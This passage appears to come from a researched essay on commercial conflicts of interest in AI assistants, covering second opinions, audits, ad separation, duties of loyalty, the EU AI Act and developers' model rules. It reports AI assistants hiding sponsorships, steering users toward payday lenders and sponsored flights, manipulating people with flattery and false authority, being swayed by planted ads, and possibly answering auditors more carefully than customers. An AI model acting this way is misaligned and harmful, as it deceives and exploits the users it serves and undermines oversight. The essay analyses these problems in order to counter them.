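In Robertson's experiments, laypeople's performance depended most on whether they had an unbiased adviser. Disclosure also improved their performance when such an adviser was available, presumably because they could then turn to that adviser instead. Cain and colleagues similarly found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side helped them discount the biased advice properly.

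The second adviser needn't be very good. In the earlier calculation, the first adviser is 90% accurate by its own standard but right for the user only 66% of the time, and the user is right 70% of the time alone. Suppose she also consults a neutral adviser who is right 80% of the time, and that everyone's mistakes are independent. If she follows only the neutral adviser, she will be right 80% of the time. If she follows the two advisers when they agree and decides for herself when they don't, she will be right 81% of the time.

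So once she has a neutral adviser, adding the biased one improves her accuracy by only about one percentage point, even though it is more skilled. Agreement between them is still reassuring, since they are right 89% of the time when they agree.

But people don't reliably seek out such advice. Robertson found that laypeople are bad at judging when they need an unbiased adviser, and he doubts that a market will supply enough of them. He suggests requiring or subsidising second opinions, paying advisers according to results, or preventing experts from knowing whose interests their advice affects.

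AI makes a second opinion much cheaper, and users don't have to worry about offending the first adviser. But a user who can't tell whose interests the first assistant serves has the same difficulty with the second. If two assistants from different companies both earn commission from the same hotel chain, their mistakes are not independent, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. An assistant with no sponsors can still be swayed by advertisements it reads on a shop's website, as the shopping agents in *CAVEAT* were.

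### Independent audits

By submitting many requests and looking for a pattern in the answers, an auditor can discover a bias that no single user could see. The same method exposes a bank's discrimination more directly than studying the bank's explanations does. If a sponsorship deal raises the rate at which an assistant recommends a hotel from 30% to 35%, an auditor needs about 1,400 requests with the deal in place and 1,400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A computer program can easily submit that many requests, which no traveller could do.

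Only the company can switch the deal off, so an outsider has to estimate how the assistant would behave without it, for example by checking whether its preferences change when a sponsorship deal starts or ends.

Qiu and Mei point out that commercial influence can come from a paying advertiser, from the platform favouring its own products, or from a third party that has planted material for the model to read. All three can skew answers in the same way, but the first calls for disclosure, the second for competition law and the third for better security. An auditor who finds a pattern of skewed answers may therefore need access to the company's records to learn who is responsible.

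Audits of language models are also easy to get wrong. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an attempt to repeat the experiments by Wu and colleagues from the published description, in which small technical choices changed the results by tens of percentage points. In one early version, only 3% of answers appeared to hide the sponsorship, compared with about 96% in the original study. The program that judged the answers had been reading the model's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user.

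Even with such errors fixed, the result depended on which model judged the answers. One judge counted 47% of the same 1,000 answers as recommending the sponsored flight, another 65% and a third 71%. A company and its auditor could therefore disagree in good faith about how biased an assistant is, unless a regulator or standards body set the method in advance. A company might also recognise an auditor's requests and answer them more carefully than its customers'.

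It also matters who pays the auditor. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to correct or expose profits overstated by hundreds of millions of dollars. Cain notes that by then many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often from the same clients. Regulators later separated the two businesses. An audit of an AI company would need the same protection from the start, with the company having no control over the auditor's fee or future work.

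### Keeping advertising out of the answer

The main chatbot companies that sell advertising promise to keep it separate from the answers. If the model has no information about who the advertisers are, it can't favour them, so the user doesn't have to judge whether it did. According to Qiu and Mei, OpenAI sells the space below ChatGPT's answers in an auction that takes into account how well an ad fits the conversation, and charges advertisers by the view or by the click.

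Separation removes the sponsor's influence on a particular recommendation, but not the provider's interest in what people talk about. A company that earns money per click gains when conversations turn to things people can buy. Suppose someone tells an assistant that she is sleeping badly. One answer suggests a fixed bedtime and less coffee, and another suggests considering a new mattress. Neither mentions a brand, and no advertiser influenced either, but a mattress advertisement fits better under the second. If the company tunes its model on revenue per conversation, the model can learn to give the second answer without any information about advertisers.

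Qiu and Mei call this kind of influence behavioural redirection and distinguish it from framing, in which the model shifts the emphasis or the evidence in favour of a whole category of products. Visibly separating advertisements from answers addresses neither. To make the separation complete, a company would also have to keep advertising revenue out of the data it uses to train and evaluate the model. Users could not check whether the company kept a promise to do this, because they cannot see its internal workings, but an auditor could.

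### Duties of loyalty

The law already deals with advisers whose clients can't judge their advice. A trustee who manages money for someone else must act in that person's interest. In English law and systems derived from it, a trustee who makes an unauthorised profit from the position generally has to hand it over, even if the beneficiary lost nothing. The beneficiary therefore only has to show that the trustee made such a profit, without proving that a decision was bad.

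Such a rule would suit AI assistants because it is very hard to show that a particular hotel recommendation was worse than it should have been, but a commission leaves a contract and a payment as evidence. Lange's proposal that developers owe their long-term users a duty of loyalty would let a court act on that evidence.

Medicine gives reason for caution, because conflicts of interest persist there even though doctors have long owed duties to their patients. Robertson retells a report by the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande from McAllen, a Texas town with exceptionally high medical costs. Gallstone pain often goes away by itself or with medication, but surgeons there increasingly operated, earning an extra $700 each time. They told themselves that the patient wouldn't change her diet and the pain would come back.

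Those surgeons may well have believed it. A duty of loyalty works best against people who know they are being disloyal, but Sah and colleagues point out that much of the bias from conflicts of interest is unconscious. Similarly, a company's model may drift towards profitable answers during training without anyone there deciding to mislead anyone. A strict ban on the profit would still cover a commission, but not the benefit of keeping a user subscribed, which every paid service seeks. A court would have to decide when seeking that benefit becomes disloyal.

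### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

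A distorting effect on behaviour is enough for the ban to apply, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended it, and the user doesn't have to notice it. A chatbot like the one in the DISARM experiment, which used flattery and false authority to push people into reckless investments, would probably fall under the ban if it did so outside an experiment.

Most of the cases in the research would not fall under the Act's prohibition, which requires significant harm. A reader who chooses a sponsored book, or a traveller who pays £20 too much for a room, has not suffered significant harm, although a company that does this to millions of people takes a great deal of money from them. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is also not manipulative in itself, so an assistant that accurately describes a sponsor's hotel but leaves out a better one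 may not be using a prohibited technique.

A neighbouring provision could matter more for the payday loans. It bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. This could plausibly cover a person with serious money problems, but a regulator would have to show that the assistant exploited her situation and did not merely answer her question badly.

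### Developers' rules about whose interests a model serves

Developers have published rules for how their models should handle conflicting interests, and they train the models to follow them. Under this approach the model refuses to work against the user, which protects her even if she suspects nothing.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets businesses that build on them restrict or adjust what Claude does, but not turn it against users. Whatever a business instructs, Claude should not deceive users in ways that damage their interests or manipulate them through tactics such as false urgency. Claude should also give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises users.

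OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by who gave them, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's. The September 2025 version bars the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself, and from steering users towards an agenda of its own by concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively.

A rule about the developer's revenue doesn't settle how a model will behave when a travel site wants to earn a commission. In the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released after that version, usually brought up a sponsor even when the user had asked for another airline. Claude 4.5 Opus, which Anthropic released shortly before it published the constitution, almost never revealed the sponsorship. Written rules leave room for interpretation, and models learn them imperfectly in training. The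 developer can also rewrite the rules at any time, and it has a commercial interest in pleasing the businesses that pay for its models.

Still, the model's behaviour may be the only protection for a user who doesn't know she needs any. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the payday lenders, while the other models usually did. All the models received the same user message and company instructions, so the difference came from how their developers had built and trained them.
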